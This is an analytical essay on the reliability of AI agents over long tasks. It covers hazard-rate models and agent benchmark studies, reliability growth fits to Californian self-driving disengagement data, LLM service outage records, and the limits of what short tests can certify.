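The hazard is the rate of failure at a given moment among runs that have not yet failed. The simplest assumption is that it stays constant. If each step fails with probability e, independently of the others, and any failed step ruins the task, then

success over T steps = (1 − e)^T

An agent that completes 98% of its ten-step requests has a per-step failure rate of e = 0.2%. At that rate, it would complete a 100-step job, which is like ten requests in a row, 82% of the time.

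Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to METR's time-horizon data, with human time in place of steps. With a constant hazard, an agent's 50% time horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, and the horizon for any success rate p follows from the half-life:

horizon at p = half-life × ln p / ln 0.5

The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the half-life, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR's estimates were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.32, given the noise. The exponential curve, which has one parameter, fitted about as well overall as METR's two-parameter logistic curve, but Ord did not compare the fits statistically.

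People did not follow the same pattern. They completed about half of the tasks that take 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard would imply a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded on more than 20% of tasks of that length.

### Falling and rising hazard

The Weibull curve allows the hazard to change:

success up to time t = exp(−(t/s)^k)

hazard at time t = (k/s) × (t/s)^(k−1)

Here s sets the timescale and k sets the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The table shows three curves that all give the agent a 98% success rate at ten steps.

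| Hazard | k | Success over 5 steps | Over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Failures in the first 5 steps, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.6 | 98.7% | 98% | 92% | 19 |
| Constant | 1 | 99.0% | 98% | 82% | 14 |
| Rising | 1.5 | 99.3% | 98% | 53% | 10 |

Within the ten steps, the curves never differ by more than about one percentage point. 1,400 requests would not reliably distinguish the three curves, even if the owner looked at when the 28 failures in the two-week test happened, as in the last column. With a constant hazard, chance alone would often move the count in that column by up to five in either direction.

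In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found that the shape parameter k was significantly below 1 for every model, which means the hazard rate falls as a task goes on. The values clustered around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people. If two agents have the same 50% horizon, the one with the lower k does better on much longer tasks and worse on much shorter ones. At ten times the 50% horizon, the success rate is 0.1% with a constant hazard rate, 6% with k = 0.6 and 20% with k = 0.37. At a tenth of the horizon, the rates are 93%, 84% and 74%.

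The choice of curve matters most for high-reliability horizons, as in Barry's comparison. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of 10 minutes with a constant hazard, but 37 seconds with k = 0.6. The logistic curve fitted METR's data slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon was 1/20 as long as the logistic's.

### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

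A pooled curve can show a falling hazard even if the hazard is constant within every task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% risk of failure at each step, and half are hard, with a 10% risk. At the first step, the average risk is 5.5%. After 20 steps, the agent has failed most of the hard tasks, so 87% of the surviving runs are on easy ones and the average risk is 2.2%. After 40 steps it is 1.2%, although the risk on each task hasn't changed.

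This matters to anyone who uses the pooled curve to decide how long to let an agent continue. For a run that has survived 40 steps, the curve correctly gives an 80% chance of surviving another 20 if nobody knows how hard the task is. But if the owner knows the task is hard, the chance is 12%, the same as it was at the start.

Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that any pooled logistic horizon curve with a slope b of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard. The slopes of 0.6 and 0.84 for Claude Opus 4.6 are both in this range.

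Zhao also considers tasks whose Weibull hazards have the same shape k and differ only by a constant multiplier. Any k of at least b can then produce the same pooled curve, including values above 1, where the hazard rises over time. In a simulation where every task had a constant hazard, a Weibull fit to the pooled results gave a shape of 0.53. Hamilton's values of around 0.6 are therefore not evidence that agents become safer as a task goes on.

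### What repeated attempts can add

Repeated attempts at the same task contain information that the pooled curve lacks. If tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, two attempts at one task will usually have the same result. Large differences between tasks also make the pooled hazard fall, so the hazard within each task must rise to produce the observed curve. In Zhao's model, this gives

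P(two attempts both succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

where S is the success curve for single attempts. With b = 0.8 and a length at which single attempts succeed half the time, both attempts succeed in 33% of cases if k is 0.8, 36% if k is 1, and 43% if k is 2.

METR's repeated attempts at the same task very often have the same outcome, which favours a rising hazard in this model. On the 228-task suite, nine of the ten strongest models had a 95% interval for k entirely above 1. But this result depends on the data used. Attempts that METR launched together might share causes of failure, and when Zhao compared only attempts from different batches, three of five models had an interval entirely above 1. None of ten models did when the analysis included only tasks that METR had timed people on. No interval in the main analyses was entirely below 1.

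Even a reliable estimate of k would describe the hazard within a task only if the early steps of a long task were as hard as those of a short one. METR's longer tasks may be harder from the start. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks* points out that many of them need specialised knowledge of cryptography or machine learning, although its author doubts that this explains the failures. End-of-task results generally can't show whether a task becomes riskier halfway through or is hard from its first step, because both kinds of task can have the same success rate.

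### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao tested that assumption by giving Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 100 chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. Each chain had a 24-step version and a 48-step version with the same first 24 steps, and the model attempted each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, and chains of 48 and 96 steps, the success rate on the first 48 steps was 32 percentage points lower in the long version.

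Much of the loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. In a follow-up experiment on Qwen3-8B, longer lists caused a drop of 11.5 points, while asking for more steps with the same lists had no clear effect. On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists caused about half of the loss. A short test can therefore underestimate the hazard of a long task even at its first steps.

The hazard also rose within runs. If it had stayed constant or fallen in every chain, the success rate over 48 steps would have been at least the average across chains of the squared 24-step success rate. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, the 48-step success rate was about 50 percentage points below that average. This comparison uses only the long version, so it doesn't depend on the assumption about early steps. It shows that the hazard rose in some chains, but not necessarily in most. Both models are small, and neither used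 tools.

### Experiments that score every step

Results from a simpler task may help explain why the hazard rises. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. Each turn named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total, so the task required no planning. Most models were almost always right on the first turn. But without writing out its reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best open model in the test, made a mistake within 15 turns in over half of its runs.

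Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with a completely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start. Because a run with no errors has not yet failed, this drop corresponds to a rising hazard. With more errors in the history, accuracy fell further, and larger models were no less affected. This additional fall occurs after a first mistake, so it matters most for tasks in which the agent can still recover.

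Agents appear to be weak at carrying information from one step to the next. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) measured the hazard rate on trivial steps after inserting blocks of irrelevant text. The text reduced accuracy far more on a counter that the model had to update at every step than on the work within each step.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* reports a sharper decline. In its tool-use task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with 2 or 4 links, 87% of the time with 8, and 13% of the time with 16. If the hazard were constant, a success rate of 87% at 8 links would fall only to 76% at 16. Judging by the rounded figures, there were about 15 runs per length, but chance is still very unlikely to explain so steep a drop. However, the models are old, and none succeeded more than 33% of the time at 16 links.

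The study's other evidence for a rising hazard is weaker. Average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. This average includes runs that had already gone wrong, and agents in the study rarely recovered from an error. Accuracy would therefore fall over time even if the risk of a first error never changed.

The study's projections also don't follow from its stated per-step success rate of 0.61. That rate gives 0.61^8, or 0.02, at 8 steps, but the published figure is 0.42. No single rate could produce both this figure and the published 0.24 at 100 steps, since a rate that gives 0.42 at 8 steps would give about 0.00002 at 100. The study may have averaged the projected success of many combinations of models and tasks. A few nearly perfect combinations would then keep the average high, which is another example of the mixture effect.

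### Experiments that compare task lengths

*Beyond pass@1* covers more realistic work, with 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each of two setups, completing 23,392 runs. In the standard setup, the mean success rate was 76% on tasks that take a person up to 5 minutes, 60% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 51% on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 52% on longer tasks.

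The study concludes that success falls faster than a constant hazard predicts. Its main example is Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 76% of the shortest tasks. The study treats tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours as four times as long as the shortest ones, so a constant hazard predicts a success rate of 0.758^4, or 33%, but the model achieved 22%. The same calculation shows a different pattern for other models.

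| Model | Up to 5 minutes | Predicted at four times the length | Observed at 30 minutes to 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 93% | 74% | 85% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 95% | 81% | 79% |
| Mistral 24B | 74% | 30% | 63% |
| Qwen3 30B | 76% | 33% | 22% |

Eight of the ten models did better than predicted, and GLM-4.5 Air fell only slightly short. The factor of four is also an assumption. People take at least six times as long on the longer tasks as on the short ones. A factor of six would lower the prediction for Qwen3 30B to 19%, which is below what it achieved.

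Neither factor is clearly right, because the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how much an agent has to do. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks of similar length. Average partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest groups of software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document tasks. The overall average therefore probably levels off more because of the mix of tasks than because the hazard falls within each type.

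Long tasks also failed early more often. GLM-4.5 Air ended 1% of the shortest tasks and 25% of the longest ones before completing the first subtask. This could mean that long tasks start with harder subtasks, as in Zhao's experiment, or just larger ones.

Newer models also do worse on tasks with more steps. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tested models on writing code for 3D worlds in which one event must cause the next. With 13 stages, the average scores of GPT-6 Astra and of Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, were roughly a fifth of their scores on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra declined much less in OpenAI's Codex tool, so an agent's hazard depends on the surrounding software as well as the model. The scores measure quality rather than success rates, so they don't give a hazard directly.

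### Early, late and steady failure

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, had agents play a game based on the marshmallow test, in which children can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, the agent could take a small reward and stop, which counted as failure, or wait for a larger one at the end. They ran 84,540 games with eight models and recorded when each game ended. They also varied the instructions, for example by telling some agents to act as a child.

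Overall, agents took the reward at the first step in 6.2% of games and at some point in 17.6%. After the first step, the average hazard was therefore only about 0.7% per step. But this pooled pattern hides three different ones:

- Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini had a nearly constant, low hazard.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly at the start.
- Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had one peak early and another late.

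Instructing a model to act as a child rather than an adult also multiplied its odds of taking the reward at a given step by 8.7. Pooling these conditions would make the hazard appear to fall even if it were constant in each. The game tests whether small, older models stick to a choice, not whether they can do difficult work, so its hazards don't apply to the owner's agent. But the results do show that one value of k can't describe all models.

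### Does error correction lower the hazard?

The formula for constant hazard assumes that every error is fatal. If an agent repairs a share c of its errors before they do damage, the hazard per step falls from the error rate e to e × (1 − c). With an error rate of 1% per step, an agent that repairs nothing completes 37% of 100-step tasks, and one that repairs nine errors in ten completes 90%. The hazard is constant in both cases. A constant hazard is therefore weaker evidence of poor error recovery than Ord suggests, because an agent that repairs many errors can have the same hazard as one that makes few.

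Sinha and colleagues found that models trained to reason before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes in their history. When models had to complete many steps in one answer, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps, while R1, its reasoning version, could do more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432 and GPT-5 over 2,100. This is strong evidence that reasoning lowers the hazard of simple repeated steps, but much weaker evidence about an agent that works for days and has to choose its own steps.

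Restarting from a correct intermediate result also helped. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value after step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate returned to about the level of a short task. In practice, someone or something must first verify that value.

Simply shortening or summarising the history is less promising. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, success fell faster with the number of steps when agents saw only a shortened history. In *Beyond pass@1*, letting agents keep notes didn't clearly improve partial credit on long tasks for any of the ten models, and it lowered the score for six.

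Agents often fail to act on evidence of their mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to review the complete records of 95 failed runs from six systems of cooperating agents. The error that led to failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, long before any visible problem. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error.

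The early faults could come from a constant hazard as well as a falling one, because a constant hazard also produces most first errors early when tasks are very hard. Agents may also repair some of their mistakes even though the sample contains no successful repairs, because a run in which the agent fixed the decisive error would probably have succeeded and so stayed out of the sample. To estimate the share of errors that agents repair, Wang and colleagues would need to read successful runs in the same way.

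## What do field records of deployed systems show?

Field records show failure rates falling for some AI systems, but they contain little evidence that anyone could have forecast the fall a year ahead. The most detailed public records come from self-driving cars tested in California. For language-model services, most public records cover outages, not wrong answers.

### Reliability growth models

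An agent may repair some of its own errors during a task, and its developer can repair faults between tasks. Reliability growth models describe the effect of the developer's repairs. The developer counts failures per unit of exposure, such as a mile or a request, fixes the faults that caused them, and fits a curve to the falling failure rate.

The usual model is a non-homogeneous Poisson process. It assumes that the numbers of failures in separate periods are independent, and that the number between times a and b has a Poisson distribution with mean

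Λ(b) − Λ(a) = ∫ₐᵇ λ(t) dt

The intensity λ(t) is the failure rate at time t, and Λ(t) is the expected total number of failures by time t. A constant λ gives the constant-rate model from the earlier examples. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) compares three formulas in which the rate can fall.

| Model | Expected total failures by time t | Limit of the total |
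|---|---|---|
| Musa-Okumoto | (1/θ₁) ln(1 + θ₁θ₂t) | None |
| Gompertz | θ₁(θ₃^(θ₂^t) − θ₃) | θ₁(1 − θ₃) |
| Weibull | θ₁(1 − exp(−θ₂t^θ₃)) | θ₁ |

All the parameters are positive, and θ₂ and θ₃ in the Gompertz formula are below 1. The Gompertz and Weibull models imply that a system will fail only a finite number of times, however long it stays in use, whereas under the Musa-Okumoto model failures become rarer but never stop. In the Gompertz model, the total number of failures can follow an S-shaped curve with a ceiling, and as with any other sigmoid, a short record may not be enough to determine that ceiling.

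In all three models, a falling failure rate eventually approaches zero, with no positive floor. If changing tools and customers keep introducing new faults into an agent, its failure rate probably has such a floor, and all three models will eventually predict too low a rate.

### Disengagements on Californian roads

Hong and colleagues analysed disengagements, events in which a car leaves autonomous mode because the technology fails or safety requires the test driver to take over. Their data cover four companies from December 2017 to November 2019. They multiplied each car's daily mileage by a failure rate common to the company's fleet:

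λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is the distance car i drove on day t, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the number of disengagements per thousand miles. The companies reported mileage by month, so each daily distance is an average over the month.

| Company | Cars | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Best of the three formulas | Fitted rate, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 224 | 0.083 | Gompertz | about 0.1 to 0.05 |
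| Cruise | 304 | 154 | 0.120 | Gompertz | 0.2 to 0.05 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 43 | 0.225 | Weibull | 10 to 0.1 |
| Zoox | 32 | 58 | 0.593 | Musa-Okumoto | constant at 0.6 |

They ranked the formulas by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score similar to BIC. For Waymo, the Gompertz model beat the Musa-Okumoto model by only 0.08 points, which is practically a tie, but the long-run forecast depends on which model is used. The next table compares the published Gompertz curve with a Musa-Okumoto curve built to have the same total over the two years and the same final rate.

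| Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Gompertz | Musa-Okumoto |
|---|---|---|
| End of the record | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Two years later | 0.011 | 0.036 |
| Ten years after the start | 0.00005 | 0.017 |

Under the Gompertz curve, a car that drove 1,000 miles every day would only ever have about 26 more disengagements, whereas the number would grow without limit under the Musa-Okumoto curve.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a flexible spline and computed 95% bands for it with the random-weight bootstrap, giving each car one random weight. The spline's AIC was better than the best formula's by 13 points for Waymo and 19 for Pony AI, so the rates probably changed in ways that the formulas could not fit. But the spline gives no forecast beyond the 730 days of data.

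In simulations, the bands' coverage was below the stated level for small fleets and close to it for fleets of more than 200 cars. Only Cruise had that many. Pony AI's band was very wide because all the company's disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove few miles, so its apparent hundredfold improvement depends heavily on those two cars.

Hong and colleagues compared expected and observed disengagements only within the two years, so they did not test any forecast. California has since published six more annual reports, which would allow a backtest for companies that kept testing.

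### Forecasts of the next failure

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) tested the forecasts of reliability growth models against 528 Waymo disengagements over 51 months. After each disengagement, every model predicted the distance to the next one. Most models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Correcting each model using its past errors removed much of the bias and brought the forecasts closer together.

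Musa-Okumoto was the best-calibrated model before correction. The Goel-Okumoto model, a Weibull model with θ₃ = 1 and therefore a finite total number of failures, was too optimistic and remained an outlier after correction. This is some evidence against assuming that Waymo's failures would run out.

However, these forecasts had very short horizons. The final estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles, which Waymo's fleet drove in about two days at its average mileage for 2018 and 2019. The data also gave only monthly totals, so Zhao and colleagues had to simulate when in the month each disengagement happened.

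Zhao and colleagues point out that even consistently accurate past forecasts give little assurance about the next forecast if the software has just changed. An update can sharply increase the failure rate, and the forecasts cannot reflect the increase until more failures occur.

### Scatter beyond the Poisson model

A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean. Pan and colleagues tested this by reanalysing the same Californian data by month. For each company, they modelled the expected number of disengagements as

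expected count in month t = miles driven × exp(α + βt)

A negative β means the rate per mile is falling. The dispersion factor φ is the sum of (observed − expected)²/expected, divided by the number of months minus the number of fitted parameters. If the counts are Poisson, φ should be close to 1. Otherwise, the standard error of β must be multiplied by √φ.

| Company | φ | Widening of the interval | Monthly change in rate, with 95% interval |
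|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2.03 | 42% | −2.1% (−5.1% to +1.0%) |
| Cruise | 1.09 | 4% | −7.0% (−9.1% to −4.7%) |
| Pony AI | 2.99 | 73% | −13.6% (−20.4% to −6.2%) |
| Zoox | 1.12 | 6% | +0.8% (−3.6% to +5.5%) |

Waymo's improvement is no longer clear after this correction, and Pan and colleagues conclude that monitoring should continue. If the monthly trend continued for a year, Waymo's rate could fall by as much as 47% or rise by as much as 13%. After five years, the upper limit on the rate would be 43 times the lower limit. In this model, the total number of failures is finite if β is negative and infinite otherwise, and Waymo's interval includes both possibilities.

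The extra scatter probably comes from causes that affect many cars in the same month, such as a software release or a new route. Hong and colleagues found almost no difference between cars of the same company after adjusting for mileage, as one would expect if the cars run the same software. Their bootstrap reweights cars, so a month that was bad for the whole fleet remains bad in every refit. The spread of the refits therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty about how good or bad future months will be.

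Multiplying the standard error by √φ is only a partial remedy. It does not explain the scatter, and it still treats months as independent. If bad months tend to follow one another, the intervals should be even wider.

### Why test records may not predict deployment

The disengagement record leaves out the events that matter most in deployment. Cruise's Gompertz curve, extended to October 2023, predicts about one disengagement per 3.6 million miles. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that Cruise cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections in August 2023. On 2 October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another vehicle had knocked the person into its path. Cruise lost its permit and never regained permission to operate without a human driver. These events do not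 refute the curve, because they were not disengagements by a test driver, but they show that serious failures of other kinds can occur even when almost no disengagements are forecast.

Driving can become more dangerous even as the disengagement rate falls. Zhao and colleagues warn that as a system improves, drivers may trust it more, pay less attention, and fail to take over when they should. Companies also have an incentive to reduce disengagements instead of improving safety.

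California's record also omitted the deployment period that a forecast would cover. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), the department required disengagement reports for testing but not for operations under a deployment permit. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, about 23 times the mileage behind its fitted curve. In April 2026, the state replaced disengagement reports with reports of system failures, hard braking and immobilised cars. The new measures are more relevant to deployment, but evaluators can't add them to the old series.

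Software updates cause a similar break, because each one can start a new curve. Suppose an update cuts the customer-service agent's failure rate from 2% to 1%. The owner would expect 28 failures in the two weeks before the update and 14 in the two weeks after. A standard test at the 5% level has about an even chance of detecting this improvement, or about one chance in three if the variance is twice the Poisson value, as it was for Waymo. If the supplier updates the model every month, the owner may have to start a new curve before learning what the last update did.

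The people who use or attack a system can change too. In 2023, activists immobilised self-driving cars in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on their hoods. Ordinary driving in 2018 could not have revealed how often that would happen. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes how the use of language models at Microsoft changed. Between April and June 2025, the number of tokens (pieces of text) generated by the service rose by 27%, and the 75th percentile of the time to complete a response rose from 0.83 to 0.91 seconds. In one case, bursts of traffic and unusual generation settings overloaded vision and reasoning models.

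### Rising outage counts

*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers eight language-model services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI, using the providers' status pages up to August 2024. Monthly incidents at ChatGPT tended to rise as visits to its website grew. Without dividing incidents by use, an evaluator can't tell whether each request became less reliable or the service had more opportunities to fail.

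The same problem affects newer figures. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports counts by the internet-testing company Ookla of days when an AI app received more than ten times its usual number of user complaints. Across four apps, these days rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. An increase this large suggests real disruption, but an app that gains users during the period also crosses a fixed threshold more easily towards the end.

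The failure rate also depends on how providers count partial outages, which affect only some users. OpenAI counts a minute of partial outage as 0.3 minutes of downtime. Chu and colleagues' totals imply that ChatGPT was down for 0.34% of the time with this weighting, or 0.64% if partial outages count in full.

Failures in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems followed strong weekly and monthly cycles. A two-week test would cover only half of a monthly cycle, so an owner could mistake a quiet half of the month for a low long-run failure rate.

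### When many copies fail together

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic signals and left Waymo cars stopped on the roads. A model that treats cars as independent would give almost zero probability to so many stopping at once. Testing more cars would not have revealed this risk unless the test had included a blackout.

A coding fault can have the same effect. In October 2021, a Pony AI car shut down its driving system and hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. Investigators traced the shutdown to a tiny rounding difference that a diagnostic check could wrongly flag as an error in the car's location. The recall covered all three affected cars. Pony AI had improved the fastest of the four companies up to 2019, but its disengagement curve contained no information about this fault.

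Copies of a language-model agent may share even more than cars do, because they often depend on one provider's servers. Ranganathan and colleagues found that 96% of 156 severe incidents at Microsoft affected only one endpoint, the address to which customers send requests. This is good isolation for the provider, but if an owner's fifty copies all use the same endpoint, one such incident can stop all fifty.

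Chu and colleagues' figures imply that ChatGPT had major outages, which affect most users, about 0.2% of the time, or 18 hours a year. Fifty agents that depended on such a service could all be down for most of those hours. If each agent instead failed independently 0.2% of the time, even ten of them would almost never be down together.

When one model fails, switching to another from the same provider may not help. Notebookcheck (2026) reports that several Claude models returned errors at the same time in late August. Chu and colleagues found that failures spread less between OpenAI's services than between Anthropic's, so the benefit of a backup depends on which systems the services share.

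### Evidence that repairs work

The clearest measured improvement comes from a repair at Microsoft. Long requests were timing out, so engineers changed the service to keep connections alive, for example by sending the answer piece by piece. Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems*, report the share of one customer's requests that ended in this kind of timeout during 2025:

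| February | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.72% | 0.47% | 0.07% | 0.01% |

This record is better evidence than an outage count because it measures errors as a share of requests. An exponential curve through the first two months would have predicted error rates of 0.08% for April and 0.014% for May, close to the actual figures. But the customer was selected to illustrate the repair, and the record covers only one type of error. The provider could have removed nearly all of these timeouts without making any answer more accurate.

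Faster recovery can also limit the damage from faults that remain. At Microsoft, automatic monitoring detected 74% of the severe incidents before customers reported them. The slowest quarter of incidents took more than 32 hours to resolve in April 2025, more than 49 hours in May, and more than 12 hours in June. The improvement in June was large, but one month is too short to establish a trend.

Companies have also fixed shared faults in vehicles. Waymo updated its cars to handle dark traffic signals better after the power cut, and Pony AI corrected its faulty code. One update can improve every car at once because the cars run the same software, which is also why one fault can affect them all.

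Not every failure leads to a repair, although the simplest growth models assume it does. In the Microsoft data, engineers resolved 28% of severe incidents by changing code or configuration, while 48% needed only monitoring because the problem was temporary or resolved itself. Some of those incidents may have led to permanent repairs later. Changes can also introduce faults, and about 20 of the 156 incidents involved missing or incorrect request headers, the technical information sent with each request.

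### The records that agents would need

To estimate an agent's growth curve, an owner needs a log of failures with their dates and severity, and the amount of work the agent did over the same period, in task-hours or tool calls. Pan and colleagues would also record the versions of the model and tools, the state of the agent's memory, the permissions in force, human interventions and every repair. The owner could then compare failure rates before and after each change.

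Counting failures per job instead of per call can reverse the conclusion. With the constant hazard of 0.2% per step from the earlier example, moving from jobs of ten tool calls to jobs of 100 raises the agent's failure rate per job from 2% to 18%, although its reliability per call has not changed. Someone reading a log that counts only jobs would think the agent had deteriorated. If the log counted only calls, they would miss the ninefold rise in the share of customers' jobs that fail.

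Pan and colleagues found no public field data set with these records for language-model agents. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025) created the main repository, which they describe in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*. It includes the Californian disengagements, attacks on image classifiers and simulated errors in cars' perception systems. Zheng and colleagues explain that companies often treat reliability data as proprietary. Microsoft's raw incident data, for example, are confidential. Public collections of agent incidents help engineers find similar cases, but they don't record how much work the agents did without incident, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

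The outage data behind Chu and colleagues' study are public and use calendar time as the exposure. OpenAI reports availability as an aggregate across models, subscription tiers and types of error, so its figures may not match any one customer's experience. The outage data are useful for estimating how often a service is unavailable, but not how often an agent completes its work correctly. All 28 of the customer-service agent's failures, for example, could be wrong answers that the server delivered without an error. *Terminology for Reporting Output Behavior Incidents in Large Language Model Services* (Gaikwad, 2026) proposes standard terms for such incidents, which would make reports easier to compare but would not supply the missing denominators.

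California's new vehicle rules require records closer to those needed to evaluate agents. Companies must report the miles that deployed vehicles travel and each time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and needs a human driver to move it. They must also report whether several of their cars stopped at the same time. With equivalent records for agents, an evaluator could estimate both the failure rate and how often copies of an agent fail together.

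## What can a short test certify, and what test would certify more?

A short test can show how a system performed and, if the failure rate is constant, put an upper bound on the rate of a failure that never occurred during the test. Claims about later dates need more evidence, some of which an evaluator can collect in the same two weeks by testing more copies and ageing them faster.

### What a test without failures shows

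The simplest limit needs no curve. Suppose the customer-service agent's 28 failures in 1,400 requests were all minor, and it made no serious mistake, such as an unauthorised refund. If serious failures happen at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in an exposure T is e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/T, or about 3/T

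For 1,400 requests, the bound is 0.21% per request, so the agent could still make about 78 serious mistakes in a year of 36,500 requests. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence here means that a system with a rate above the bound would pass such a test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound.

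A promise about a future period needs much more exposure. For a 95% chance of no serious failure over a horizon H, λ must be at most 0.0513/H. The upper bound is that low only if

T = (2.996/0.0513) × H, or about 58H

A promise for one year therefore requires 58 years of operation, or 2.1 million requests, without a serious failure. The table gives the same calculation for other promises, all at 95% confidence.

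| Promised chance of no serious failure over H | Failure-free exposure needed | Horizon supported by two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 × H | 3.2 days |
| 90% | 28 × H | 12 hours |
| 95% | 58 × H | 5.8 hours |
| 99% | 298 × H | 1.1 hours |

One serious failure during the test would raise the upper bound to 4.74/T and the multiplier for a 95% promise from 58 to 92.

### When many copies can replace one long run

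If the hazard is constant, only the total exposure matters, so 1,523 copies running for two weeks provide as much evidence as one copy running for 58 years. This also requires that the copies fail independently and handle requests like those they will receive later.

Copies of one model are unlikely to fail independently. If the failure counts of any two copies have a correlation of 0.01, the average of 1,523 copies is only as precise as the average of 94 independent ones, and adding copies can never make it more precise than the average of 100 independent ones. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that if tests may be correlated and the earlier evidence is weak, a cautious assessor's confidence can fall as successful runs accumulate. The assessor can attribute a long run of successes to dependence between the tests instead of a low failure rate.

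Parallel testing also misses failures that depend on a system's age. A thousand copies that all stopped at session 8 would have missed the memory decline that Zhu and colleagues observed. Parallel testing is also likely to miss rare changes in the world. If a supplier changes a tool about once a year, a two-week test has a 4% chance of including the change, whether the owner runs one copy or a thousand.

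Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), point out that if the failure rate changes over time, the evaluator would have to put the system into the state it reaches at each later time and test it there. For an agent, this is partly possible. Pan and colleagues list several ways to speed up a test, including "use-rate acceleration", in which the system completes more tasks in the same time. If a request takes 30 seconds, one copy can work through a year's 36,500 requests in 13 days and accumulate a year's memory. However, this ages only the parts of the agent that change with use, so an access key that expires after 90 days will still be valid on day 13.

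### The limits described in 1993

Butler and Finelli of NASA considered software that is allowed a failure probability of only 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. Such software fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so a test of one copy would take over a million years to produce its first failure, and a test of 10,000 copies would take 114 years. Even then, one failure would give a very imprecise estimate of the rate.

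They also showed that fitting a growth curve doesn't avoid this problem. In one experiment, repairs had reduced a program's failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six versions. A line through the logarithms of these probabilities predicted that the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs. But the 23rd fault would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years, so nobody could check the prediction in time.

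Adding backup systems doesn't easily solve this problem either. If several independently written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, two will almost never fail together. But if two actually fail together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test will probably not reveal it. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. An owner who uses a second model to check the first faces the same difficulty.

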